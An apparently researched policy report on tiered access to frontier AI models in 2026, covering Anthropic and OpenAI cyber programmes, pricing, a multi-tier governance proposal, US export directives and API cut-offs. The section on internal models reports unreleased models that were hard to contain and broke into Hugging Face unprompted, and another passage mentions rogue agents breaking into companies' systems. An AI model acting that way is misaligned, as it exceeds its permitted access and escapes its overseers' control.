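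Individuals such as independent researchers and volunteer software maintainers can apply for the lowest level, Defense Access. They need a paid account and a government photo ID, and Anthropic may ask them for a live selfie. Organisations must provide their legal name, address and registration number. Red Team Access is for organisations that test a system's defences with authorised attacks, and it also requires background checks, company-controlled devices and evidence of past work. Specialized Access covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

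Approved members must still follow Anthropic's full usage policy. At every level of access, the company prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and any request with a stated malicious intent. The biology safeguards also stay on, because Anthropic runs a separate verification programme for the life sciences. Members must let Anthropic retain their data unless they have an exemption, and they must change their API keys (the codes that identify a customer's software) at least every seven days so that a stolen key soon stops working.

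Anthropic lets people benefit from Mythos without letting them give it instructions. Customers on its Enterprise plans can have Mythos scan their code for flaws and receive a list of findings with suggested repairs. Security companies are building Mythos into their own products in the same way. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the greatest risk comes from direct access, because a user can steer the model towards harm. A customer who can only receive repairs cannot ask for an attack. The drawback is that the customer can use Mythos only for tasks that somebody else has chosen.

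### How OpenAI's programme compares

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. In April it added higher levels of verification and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse fewer security requests. OpenAI's stated aim was to make such tools as widely available as possible while preventing misuse, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. This policy was much more open than Anthropic's at the time, when only the Glasswing partners could use Mythos Preview.

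The programme is now called Daybreak, and the two companies' schemes have become more alike:

| Level | Who can apply | Typical work | Most capable models with looser safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Mythos 5.2 |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Mythos 5.2 |
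| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Test attacks on critical infrastructure | Mythos 5.2 |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, checking repairs | GPT-6 Sol |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security tests | GPT-6.2 Astra; GPT-6 Cyber with separate approval |

For independent researchers, Anthropic and OpenAI have swapped positions since April. Anthropic will give a verified individual its most capable model for defensive work. OpenAI will give the same person fewer refusals from GPT-6 Sol, but its newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards outside Daybreak Red, which individuals cannot apply for. OpenAI also warns that approval is not automatic and that no contract or purchase guarantees it. This is probably good for safety, but it makes access harder for large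 customers to plan around.

### What a long task costs

Claude's free plan does not include Fable, so when Anthropic describes the model as available to all users, it means all paying users. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable models on your plan*, subscribers to the more expensive Max plan could spend up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable 5 and 5.1, while subscribers to the basic Pro plan had to buy extra credits for every use. Anthropic had included Fable 5 in the Pro plan at no extra cost for several weeks after the launch, until July 19. It had warned from the start that demand would be hard to predict and that it might not have enough computing capacity.

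Businesses and programmers who use the API pay by the token. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Suppose that an AI agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, reads 2 million tokens of code and documents and writes 200,000 tokens. The cost is:

(2 × $8) + (0.2 × $40) = $16 + $8 = $24

At Fable 5's launch prices of $10 and $50, the same task cost $30. It would have cost more than $60 with Mythos Preview, because Fable 5 launched at less than half of Mythos Preview's price. Customers can pay double Fable 5.2's standard price for its fast mode, which brings the task to $48.

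The actual bill is often lower, because an agent rereads much of the same material and Anthropic charges less for text that its system has already processed and stored. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic cut that charge by 75 per cent in September without changing its basic prices. Stored text can account for half or more of the tokens in some long tasks, and Anthropic expected the cut to save customers about 25 per cent on typical work and up to 45 per cent on heavy use of agents, according to TechSpot. Fable 5.2's charge for stored text is $0.20 per million tokens. If half of the input in the example were stored text, the task would cost $16.20, plus anything Anthropic charges for storing it.

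These sums are trivial for a large company. The payments firm Stripe reported that Fable 5 took a day to make a change across 50 million lines of code, work that would have taken a team more than two months. An individual who ran one $24 task every weekday would spend more than $6,000 a year. Anthropic's most ambitious examples cost far more than $24 each. It reports that Fable 5.2 can coordinate hundreds of subagents, which are copies of a model that each work on part of a problem. If 100 subagents each used as many tokens as the agent in the $24 example, the bill would be $2,400.

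How much people lose by being priced out of Fable 5.2 depends on their work. Anthropic recommends its Opus 5.5 model for most everyday tasks. On FrontierCode 2.0, a test of programming to a professional standard, Opus 5.5 scores 45.5 per cent and Fable 5.2 scores 49.1 per cent, so many programmers would hardly notice the difference. The gap is wider on a test of scientific research, 58.7 per cent against 74.6 per cent, so a scientist without a grant has more to lose than a hobbyist who writes apps.

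Price is also a poor way of keeping out dangerous users. A criminal gang can afford $24, while a volunteer who maintains free software that millions rely on may not be able to pay it every day. In August Anthropic set up a $35 million fund to help organisations secure such software. The fund pays in Claude credits, and Anthropic is starting with a small number of larger pilot grants. The fund will help some of the people the price excludes, but they have to depend on Anthropic's generosity.

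### The case for tiers

A classifier often can't determine from a request's wording whether it is dangerous. A hospital's security team and a gang planning to extort money from the hospital might both ask Claude to find flaws in the same software. Unless Anthropic can tell them apart, it has to either help the gang or refuse the hospital. Checking who is asking helps. The check is imperfect because people can lie about their intentions, but an attacker who has shown a passport is easier to trace.

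Tiers can also make a model public sooner. Without the safeguards, Anthropic would probably have kept all of Mythos within Project Glasswing for longer, since it was unlikely to offer everyone an unrestricted version in June. With them, people could start using the model for everything the safeguards didn't block. Even *Behold Mythos!*, a critical article in the newsletter The Batch, called the division reasonable while security teams were still preparing for AI-assisted attacks.

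Chai Toh and Vasu Raj Jain of the SAFE AI Foundation want to extend the idea to the whole industry. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, they propose three tiers:

1. "AI for Learning" covers systems of deliberately limited ability, for students and the general public. People could use them anonymously, and developers could publish the weights.
2. "AI for Exploration" covers more capable systems for research and business. Users would have to identify themselves as the systems became more powerful.
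3. "Full-Scale Frontier AI" covers the most capable systems. Only vetted organisations could use them, for approved purposes, and a record would be kept of everything they did.

A system's tier depends on four things: its capability (C), its autonomy (A), the seriousness of the domain it works in (D), and a combined measure of its intended use and demonstrated safety (S). Each produces a tier from 1 to 3, and the highest of them applies:

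T = max(T_C, T_A, T_D, T_S)

A developer therefore couldn't put a powerful autonomous agent in tier 1 by advertising it as a homework tutor. That purpose would fit tier 1, but the agent's autonomy would put it in tier 3, and the higher tier would apply.

Toh and Jain also set a limit on how widely a developer may offer a system. They write the breadth of access as X, which runs from 0 (nobody can use the system) to 1 (anyone can download it anonymously), and require that

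X ≤ B(C, A, D, S)

B is the widest access that the system's risks permit. It falls or stays level as capability, autonomy or the seriousness of the domain increases, and rises or stays level as the developer demonstrates more safety. It reaches zero at a certain maximum capability. The formula makes the principle precise, but the paper gives no numbers for B, so the formula alone could not settle a dispute about a particular model.

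Anthropic's arrangement would probably fail this test. Fable 5.2 is at the frontier, and it can work for days while directing other agents. That puts it at or near the top of the proposal's five-level scale of autonomy, and high autonomy pushes a system towards the third tier, which is only for vetted organisations. Anyone with a paid account can use Fable. Anthropic could answer that the classifiers make Fable less dangerous than Mythos, so the two should be judged separately. That is a fair point about viruses and cyberattacks, but the classifiers leave Fable's autonomy largely intact.

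Toh and Jain acknowledge that their scheme would concentrate capability in fewer hands. They hope to reduce the problem by keeping the second tier broad and giving vetted researchers access to the third. But a small business that uses Fable today would lose it and have to use a model below the frontier. That is a serious drawback if Anthropic's classifiers work as well as its tests suggest.

### Who sets the criteria

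Anthropic publishes fairly clear criteria for access to Mythos, as Kembery and colleagues asked frontier companies to do. It aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, though heavy demand has delayed Red Team decisions. Rejected applicants can still use Anthropic's generally available models and can reapply after seven days.

However, the second application also goes to Anthropic, whose programme rules offer no appeal to anybody else. Anthropic may also narrow or withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. That condition gives users some protection, but Anthropic wrote the policies and decides whether somebody has broken them.

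A testing firm with no recognised accreditation and no public credit for discovering a flaw must have been registered for at least a year before it can get Red Team Access. The rule is a sensible way to screen out front companies, but it also excludes a skilled team that started six months ago. Only Anthropic can currently make an exception for such a team, so an applicant may have good reason to want a second opinion from an outside reviewer who could make one.

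The problem is worse when a restriction also protects the developer's business. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic additionally reduced the quality of its help with building highly capable AI. It did not tell users when this happened, although it disclosed the practice in a long technical document. *Behold Mythos!* reports that the policy analyst Dean Ball called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the rule so that Fable either refused openly or passed the request to a weaker model and notified the user.

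The reversal shows that public anger can sometimes achieve what an appeal would. But it succeeded because the people affected were AI researchers and developers, who read technical documents and have large audiences. A small laboratory whose biology requests keep going to an older model has much less influence. The Batch also objects to the revised rule because it still lets Anthropic restrict people who might compete with it. It compares the rule to Microsoft forbidding programmers to use Windows to write rival software. Anthropic may have sincere safety reasons for limiting this work, but a company cannot judge impartially whether its competitors need restricting.

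Toh and Jain prefer to have an independent evaluation body, such as a national AI safety institute, choose the tiers, with an international organisation setting common standards. They describe self-assignment, in which developers choose their own tiers, as fast but lacking "independent verification". An independent body would remove the commercial conflict of interest, but it could still make mistakes, and the proposal does not describe how a rejected applicant could challenge one.

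### Models that stay inside the company

In the strictest tier, a developer keeps the model for its own staff, and outsiders cannot apply for access. Anthropic and OpenAI both have models in this tier that are far more powerful than anything they sell, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Axios report from November 24. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely, and that the models had been difficult or even impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

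Staff are debating whether the companies should stop releasing future frontier models to the public. Some think the safety problems can be solved, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Several employees told Mills that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were. The sources are anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how many of their colleagues share these views. But in the replies Mills reports, neither company disputes that the models are hard to control.

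OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. For example, the spokesperson said, Anthropic had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

In its reply, Anthropic identifies the main weakness of keeping models internal as a safety measure. Restricting a model to the company stops outsiders from misusing it, but does little about a model that misbehaves on its own. Unreleased models broke into Hugging Face, and no customer had asked them to. A model that misbehaves endangers the company's staff as soon as they start using it, along with anyone whose computers it can reach.

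The public could benefit from a model it can't use. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and everybody can now build on the result. Some people favour keeping the best models inside the companies and letting outsiders use them through products for particular fields, such as science and business. Enterprise customers already receive repairs from Mythos in a similar way, but under this arrangement nobody outside the companies could apply for the model itself.

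Such a policy would give developers a large advantage, because they could use the best models to write software, conduct research and build even better models while their customers and competitors used weaker ones. A security firm must prove its identity, limit its users and accept monitoring before Anthropic lets it use Mythos for test attacks. If Anthropic kept a more powerful model to itself, it would set and enforce the rules for its own staff.

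Toh and Jain would not regard an internal tier as a solution for models that their developers can't control. They propose a maximum level of capability and autonomy above which nobody should build or deploy a system, however few people have access to it. The insiders who want to stop training new models have reached much the same view.

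## US government limits on Anthropic and OpenAI models in 2026

Anthropic sets the terms for using Claude, and in 2026 the US government challenged its right to do so. The conflict began with the Pentagon, which had signed a $200 million contract with the company in July 2025. Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use its models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted to use them for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

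### The Pentagon's supply-chain label

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department of Defense, told officials to put the phrase "any lawful use" into the department's AI contracts. Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept it. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3 Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later the department ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

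The label lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and stop contractors from using it on defence work. It did not affect anyone else's access.

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract. A hospital that depends on an outside supplier's model has much the same worry, but unlike the Pentagon, it cannot shut the supplier out of a whole market. The Pentagon's defenders can also argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide which lawful operations an army carries out.

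Anthropic argued in court that the label was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority. A developer's control over its model may have served the public in this case, because Anthropic's refusal also protected Americans under surveillance, who have no say in how the Pentagon buys software.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two separate legal grounds, and the courts reached different results. *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that in August a judge in California found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for criticising its views on AI. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon on the other ground, a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude despite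 losing in California.

On October 13 Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Frazier objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, even though Congress's own words suggest the law was aimed at other threats.

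The petition was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. Morse based the prediction on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

### Executive Order 14409

While that dispute was in the courts, the government was working out how to deal with models that are good at hacking. On June 2 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' cyberattack and defence capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US electronic intelligence agency, uses the results to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".

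Officials also had to design a voluntary scheme in which a developer could:

1. ask the government whether a model in development is a covered frontier model;
2. give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. work with the government to choose the partners who get the model early.

The 30 days come before the release to partners, so the general public could wait much longer than a month. But the order might widen access for some organisations, because it directed agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate.

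The section of Trump's order on releasing models does not authorise any compulsory licence or advance clearance, but another clause preserves the powers that departments already have under other laws. Ten days later, the Department of Commerce used an existing licensing system.

### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for noncompliance, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story in News Times. The law firm Spencer Fane estimates in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that Anthropic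 had about 90 minutes to act.

Officials alleged that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick cited in the letter the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models. Anthropic complained that he had given no specific details of the concern.

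Anthropic switched off both models for all customers worldwide. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company objected that applying the same standard to all frontier developers would stop nearly all their new releases. It still wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, through a process that Congress has set out in law and that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

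### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Developers can block whole countries because an internet connection usually shows roughly where a user is, but it does not show the user's nationality. A location check would have admitted a French engineer working in Boston, whom the directive excluded, and blocked an American on holiday in Paris. Lawful permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, so Anthropic would also have had to check immigration papers as well as passports.

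Business customers made the problem harder. Suppose an American company has built Fable into a tool for its sales staff. All requests reach Anthropic through the company's API account, whether the person typing is a US citizen or a contractor in India. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could also reach autonomous agents and any other system that sends prompts to the model automatically. Each customer would have needed to find out who was behind every request.

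Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic could have built such checks with enough time, but the directive took effect immediately, so the only safe way to comply was to shut everyone out.

Americans therefore lost access to the models too, including people who used them to protect American computers. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers publicly objected that the ban was hampering legitimate defensive work, according to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026). Customers could still use Anthropic's older, less capable models.

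Weakening a developer's control does not always make users more secure. On the evening of June 12, Anthropic lost control of its model and its customers lost access to it, with the power to deny access having passed to an official who owed those customers no explanation.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

Lutnick's directive was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to stop chip companies from supplying specific Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, but it had never used one to cut off every foreigner.

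In the letter, which Bloomberg published on June 16, Lutnick cited two sources of authority. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, examines both. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A regulation also lets it require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence users in certain countries. That regulation does not obviously justify refusing access to ordinary civilians in countries such as Norway.

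A more basic difficulty, raised in Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is whether a person who uses a model has received an export. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country. But a Fable user receives only the model's answers, not its weights, design or source code.

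The department had also taken the opposite view in 2009, 2011 and 2014, when it advised companies that remote use of software on somebody else's computers was not an export. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, and there would be little need for the bill if the department already had that power.

The department's best argument is distillation. If a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable's answers, letting it use Fable gives it some of the technology. Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers do this. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* responds with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers can laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. The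 comparison isn't perfect, because copying a model from its answers may be much more efficient, but it fits the existing rules better than the department's position does.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 to overturn the directive. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, before any court had settled the question, so a court may have little reason to rule.

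On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick to ask what evidence he had for the decision, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who would decide when access could resume (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026)). In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

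### GPT-5.6 and the return of Fable

On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations, including their foreign employees. More than 100 companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5, which Anthropic had made safe enough for general use, stayed offline, so the model with looser safeguards returned first. That order makes sense only if the government trusted a short list of known users more than it trusted the safeguards.

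OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day in much the same way. It had been showing the model to officials for a month and expected it might have to stagger the release. It had not expected the government to approve each customer or to limit the launch to about 20 companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*. The limit applied to all three versions, including Luna, the cheapest.

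OpenAI complied but publicly objected. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it argued that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, defenders and partners abroad. It accepted the limit as the quickest route to a wide release while the government worked out a repeatable process.

On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on Anthropic, 18 days after imposing them. He cited the company's commitments to detect and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. He reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to important new models, assign staff to work with them, and supply computing power for their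 tests.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Paying customers | Selected Glasswing partners | Not yet released |
| June 12 | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| June 26 | No customers | Over 100 US organisations | About 20 companies |
| July 1 | Paying customers | Approved organisations | Approved companies |
| July 9 | Paying customers | Approved organisations | General release |

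OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public after further tests by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to stay and answer questions. A source told Axios that the administration had then approved the release, but a White House official denied it. "No such permission is required or granted," Axios quoted the official as saying. The official added that companies alone decide the timing and scope of their releases.

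The official was right that OpenAI needed nobody's approval under the executive order. But the government had just forced Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, to withdraw two models, and Amodei had reportedly resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily. OpenAI could legally have ignored the request to hold back GPT-5.6, but it would have risked receiving a letter like Lutnick's. In practice, the government decided how many customers could use the model on its first day, even though it says it has no power to do so.

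### The unpublished framework

Officials finished the voluntary review framework by the order's August 1 deadline. The White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers the hacking capabilities of advanced American models and appeared weeks after rogue AI agents broke into companies' systems.

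Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the records under freedom of information law and then sued for them. By mid-September the government had handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026). The government had also agreed with Protect Democracy to produce more documents, but it later declined to release key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework was still secret at the start of November, three months after it was completed.

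The executive order outlines the scheme, but outsiders don't know how it works. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system and asks which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether developers who take part may still share models with foreign governments. The last question could affect Britain's AI Security Institute, which tested Fable 5 before its launch.

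### Why governments want to see models first

It is worth looking for problems before release because a developer can withdraw a dangerous hosted model within hours but cannot take back an attack tool that somebody has already made with it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares the most capable models to sensors, lasers and aircraft electronics, which have both civilian and military uses and which governments already control. Early access gives agencies time to investigate how a model could help an attacker. Intelligence agencies may also know about threats that a company does not, and they do not lose sales when a launch slips. Review can also give defenders a head start, as Project Glasswing did for its partners.

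The GPT-5.6 delay was fairly short, at 13 days, but its benefit to the public is hard to judge because the government has not published its testers' findings. According to Anthropic, CAISI researchers considered Fable's safeguards extraordinarily strong both before and after the June update. If that is accurate, the assessment by the government's own experts does little to justify taking the model away from everyone.

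A voluntary scheme may also miss the developers that most need review. The Congressional Research Service warns of gaps if major companies decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that federal systems holding sensitive details of many frontier models could become a target for hackers.

### Secret criteria and the advantage to large firms

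Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer could train a model to do well on published test questions and a detailed list of dangerous tasks might help attackers. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish who makes the decision, how long it takes, what kinds of capability trigger a review and how a company can contest the result. The European Union's AI Office can also demand access to models, but it does so under published law.

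After the June shutdown, Anthropic began drafting an industry scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate methods of getting past safeguards. The scale rates each method by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily people can discover it. With a shared scale, Anthropic and Lutnick could at least have used the same criteria when they argued in June. The scale may favor the largest companies because they are writing it, though Anthropic has invited other developers to join.

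The secret framework already appears to favour large developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the companies that have read the rules are large, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wants the White House to publish the framework. A small developer that cannot read the rules may design a model that fails them. It would also struggle to keep a team of experts in Washington for days, as OpenAI did, or to set aside computing power for government tests.

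Large developers give up some of their independence in exchange for this advantage. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, warns of "capture", in which a government can shape what a company sells. A company that negotiates alone, without a common standard to point to, is easier to pressure. It may also want to give way, since being a trusted government partner can help it win contracts and keep competitors out. Anthropic had particular reason to cooperate in June because it was already fighting the Pentagon's label and preparing to sell shares to the public.

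### What allies lost

RUSI sees these events as part of a wider process that scholars call securitisation. Officials present an issue as an existential threat, then use its urgency to justify exceptional measures and to leave decisions to a smaller group, without the usual debate and disclosure. RUSI accepts that frontier AI deserves some attention from security agencies, but objects that a few people now decide who may use the models, on terms that nobody else can see.

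People outside the United States have the least influence over such decisions. The June directive applied equally to a British hospital and a Russian intelligence officer, and European leaders who met Trump and Amodei at the G7 summit that month did not discuss it. RUSI expects the episode to strengthen demands for "AI sovereignty", a country's ability to build and run AI without depending on foreigners. British defence and technology companies have announced plans for a sovereign frontier model, and the European Commission wants more computing infrastructure and software of its own. RUSI doubts that such plans will bring real independence.

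Countries that cannot afford a frontier model may turn to Chinese open-weight ones. Singapore's national AI programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A policy meant to keep American capabilities from China could therefore give Chinese developers more customers. This would happen slowly, and customers who need the best model would still have to buy American, but a government planning for the next decade has reason to care about reliable access as well as quality.

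RUSI wants governments and developers to agree on a shared vocabulary for access and to publish what triggers a review and what makes a partner "trusted". It acknowledges that standards bodies work more slowly than governments that want to act quickly, and suggests starting with minimum disclosure rules. An old principle of computer security is that people should get only the access they need, for only as long as they need it. RUSI applies this principle to the government too. For example, it asks whether a cyber review requires 30 days or whether that was just the period officials could negotiate.

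American companies can offer foreign customers some reassurance. Microsoft has promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its cloud services in Europe. Such a promise would have limited value against a directive like Lutnick's, which took effect within hours and carried criminal penalties. Anthropic obeyed the same evening, and the lawsuit challenging the directive came from a customer eleven days later.

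## API cut-offs and proposals for a duty to serve

Developers also cut off customers without a government order. Businesses that have built a product on a developer's model have the most to lose, because the product may stop working when access ends. The developer often sells a competing product.

### Windsurf and OpenAI lose Claude

Windsurf sells a coding agent, a program that writes and reviews software for its users. In spring 2025 its revenue was running at $100 million a year, and its default model was a version of Claude. In early May the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company. *AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) reports that less than a month later Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it was ending the company's access.

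According to Windsurf's *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025), the company lost nearly all the capacity it bought directly from Anthropic for the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models. Other firms that hosted Claude could not make up the shortfall in time. Windsurf therefore ended free users' direct access to those models and offered all users a discount on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some frustrated users left for competitors.

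Anthropic first said it was saving capacity for "sustainable partnerships". Two days after the notice, its co-founder Jared Kaplan said more bluntly that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI". Kaplan also mentioned a shortage of computing power, but confirmed that the reported sale was the main reason, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025). The sale to OpenAI never went through, and another coding company, Cognition, bought Windsurf in July. Within days, Windsurf's paying users had direct access to a newer Claude model.

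That summer Anthropic also revoked OpenAI's own access to Claude. Crouse (2025), in *Claude API Controversy*, reports that OpenAI's engineers had been using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to test GPT-5 before its launch. Anthropic called this a direct violation of its terms and appears to have given no notice. OpenAI replied that comparing its models with a rival's was "industry standard". Anthropic said it would still let OpenAI use Claude for benchmarking and safety evaluations, according to The American Bazaar. The cut-off probably had little practical effect, since OpenAI released GPT-5 about a week later.

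### OpenAI's dispute over Cursor

The first case of 2026 involved a customer of Cursor, which was itself an Anthropic customer and the largest independent coding agent at the time. Cursor let people choose among models from several developers, including Claude. Ramzanali and Rajan write that press reports in January suggested Anthropic had restricted the use of Claude through Cursor by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company.

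In August Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, completed a $60 billion purchase of Cursor. Two weeks later, on August 28, OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying its models to Cursor on November 12. *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* says that OpenAI could not be confident SpaceX would respect its terms of service. It says that Twitter broke a contract with OpenAI after Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. OpenAI would keep supplying its existing models during the 76-day notice period, but Cursor would not get OpenAI's next model, Astra.

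Musk answered that he "couldn't care less", according to Reuters' *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor* (2026). He had little reason to worry. The Business Index's *OpenAI Cut Cursor's Access Over Just 5% of Its Usage* (2026) reported that Cursor put OpenAI's share of its traffic at only 5 per cent, and Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor within hours of the announcement. Developers who preferred OpenAI's models could also have kept using them in Cursor by opening their own API accounts.

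The cut-off never happened. OpenAI extended the deadline when it arrived and announced a new agreement with SpaceX on December 2. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cursor, now called Grok Build, carries the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra. In return, OpenAI obtained stronger protections governing how SpaceX can use its models and their answers.

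Windsurf and Cursor ran into trouble with their model suppliers because of who owned them or might soon own them. Neither supplier accused the customer itself of misusing a model. Cursor had 76 days to adapt and several other suppliers, whereas Windsurf had five days and relied heavily on the supplier it was losing. A business that depends on a single model is therefore in a much weaker position, even if it has done nothing wrong.

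### What the contracts allow

OpenAI could cancel Cursor's contract because it had a change-of-control clause, which lets a supplier end the contract when someone else takes over the customer. Such clauses are common, since a supplier may not want to deal with an owner it did not choose. This one gave OpenAI only a limited time to act and capped how much notice it could give. OpenAI says it gave Cursor the maximum.

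Anthropic relied on a different term against OpenAI. Its commercial terms forbid customers to use Claude to "build a competing product", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*. OpenAI and xAI also restrict competing uses of their models. Read broadly, Anthropic's ban could cover every coding agent that runs on Claude, because Anthropic sells its own, Claude Code. Anthropic does business with companies that make such agents, so in practice it chooses when to enforce the ban. A start-up that wants to compare Claude with another model has to guess whether Anthropic will treat the comparison as competition.

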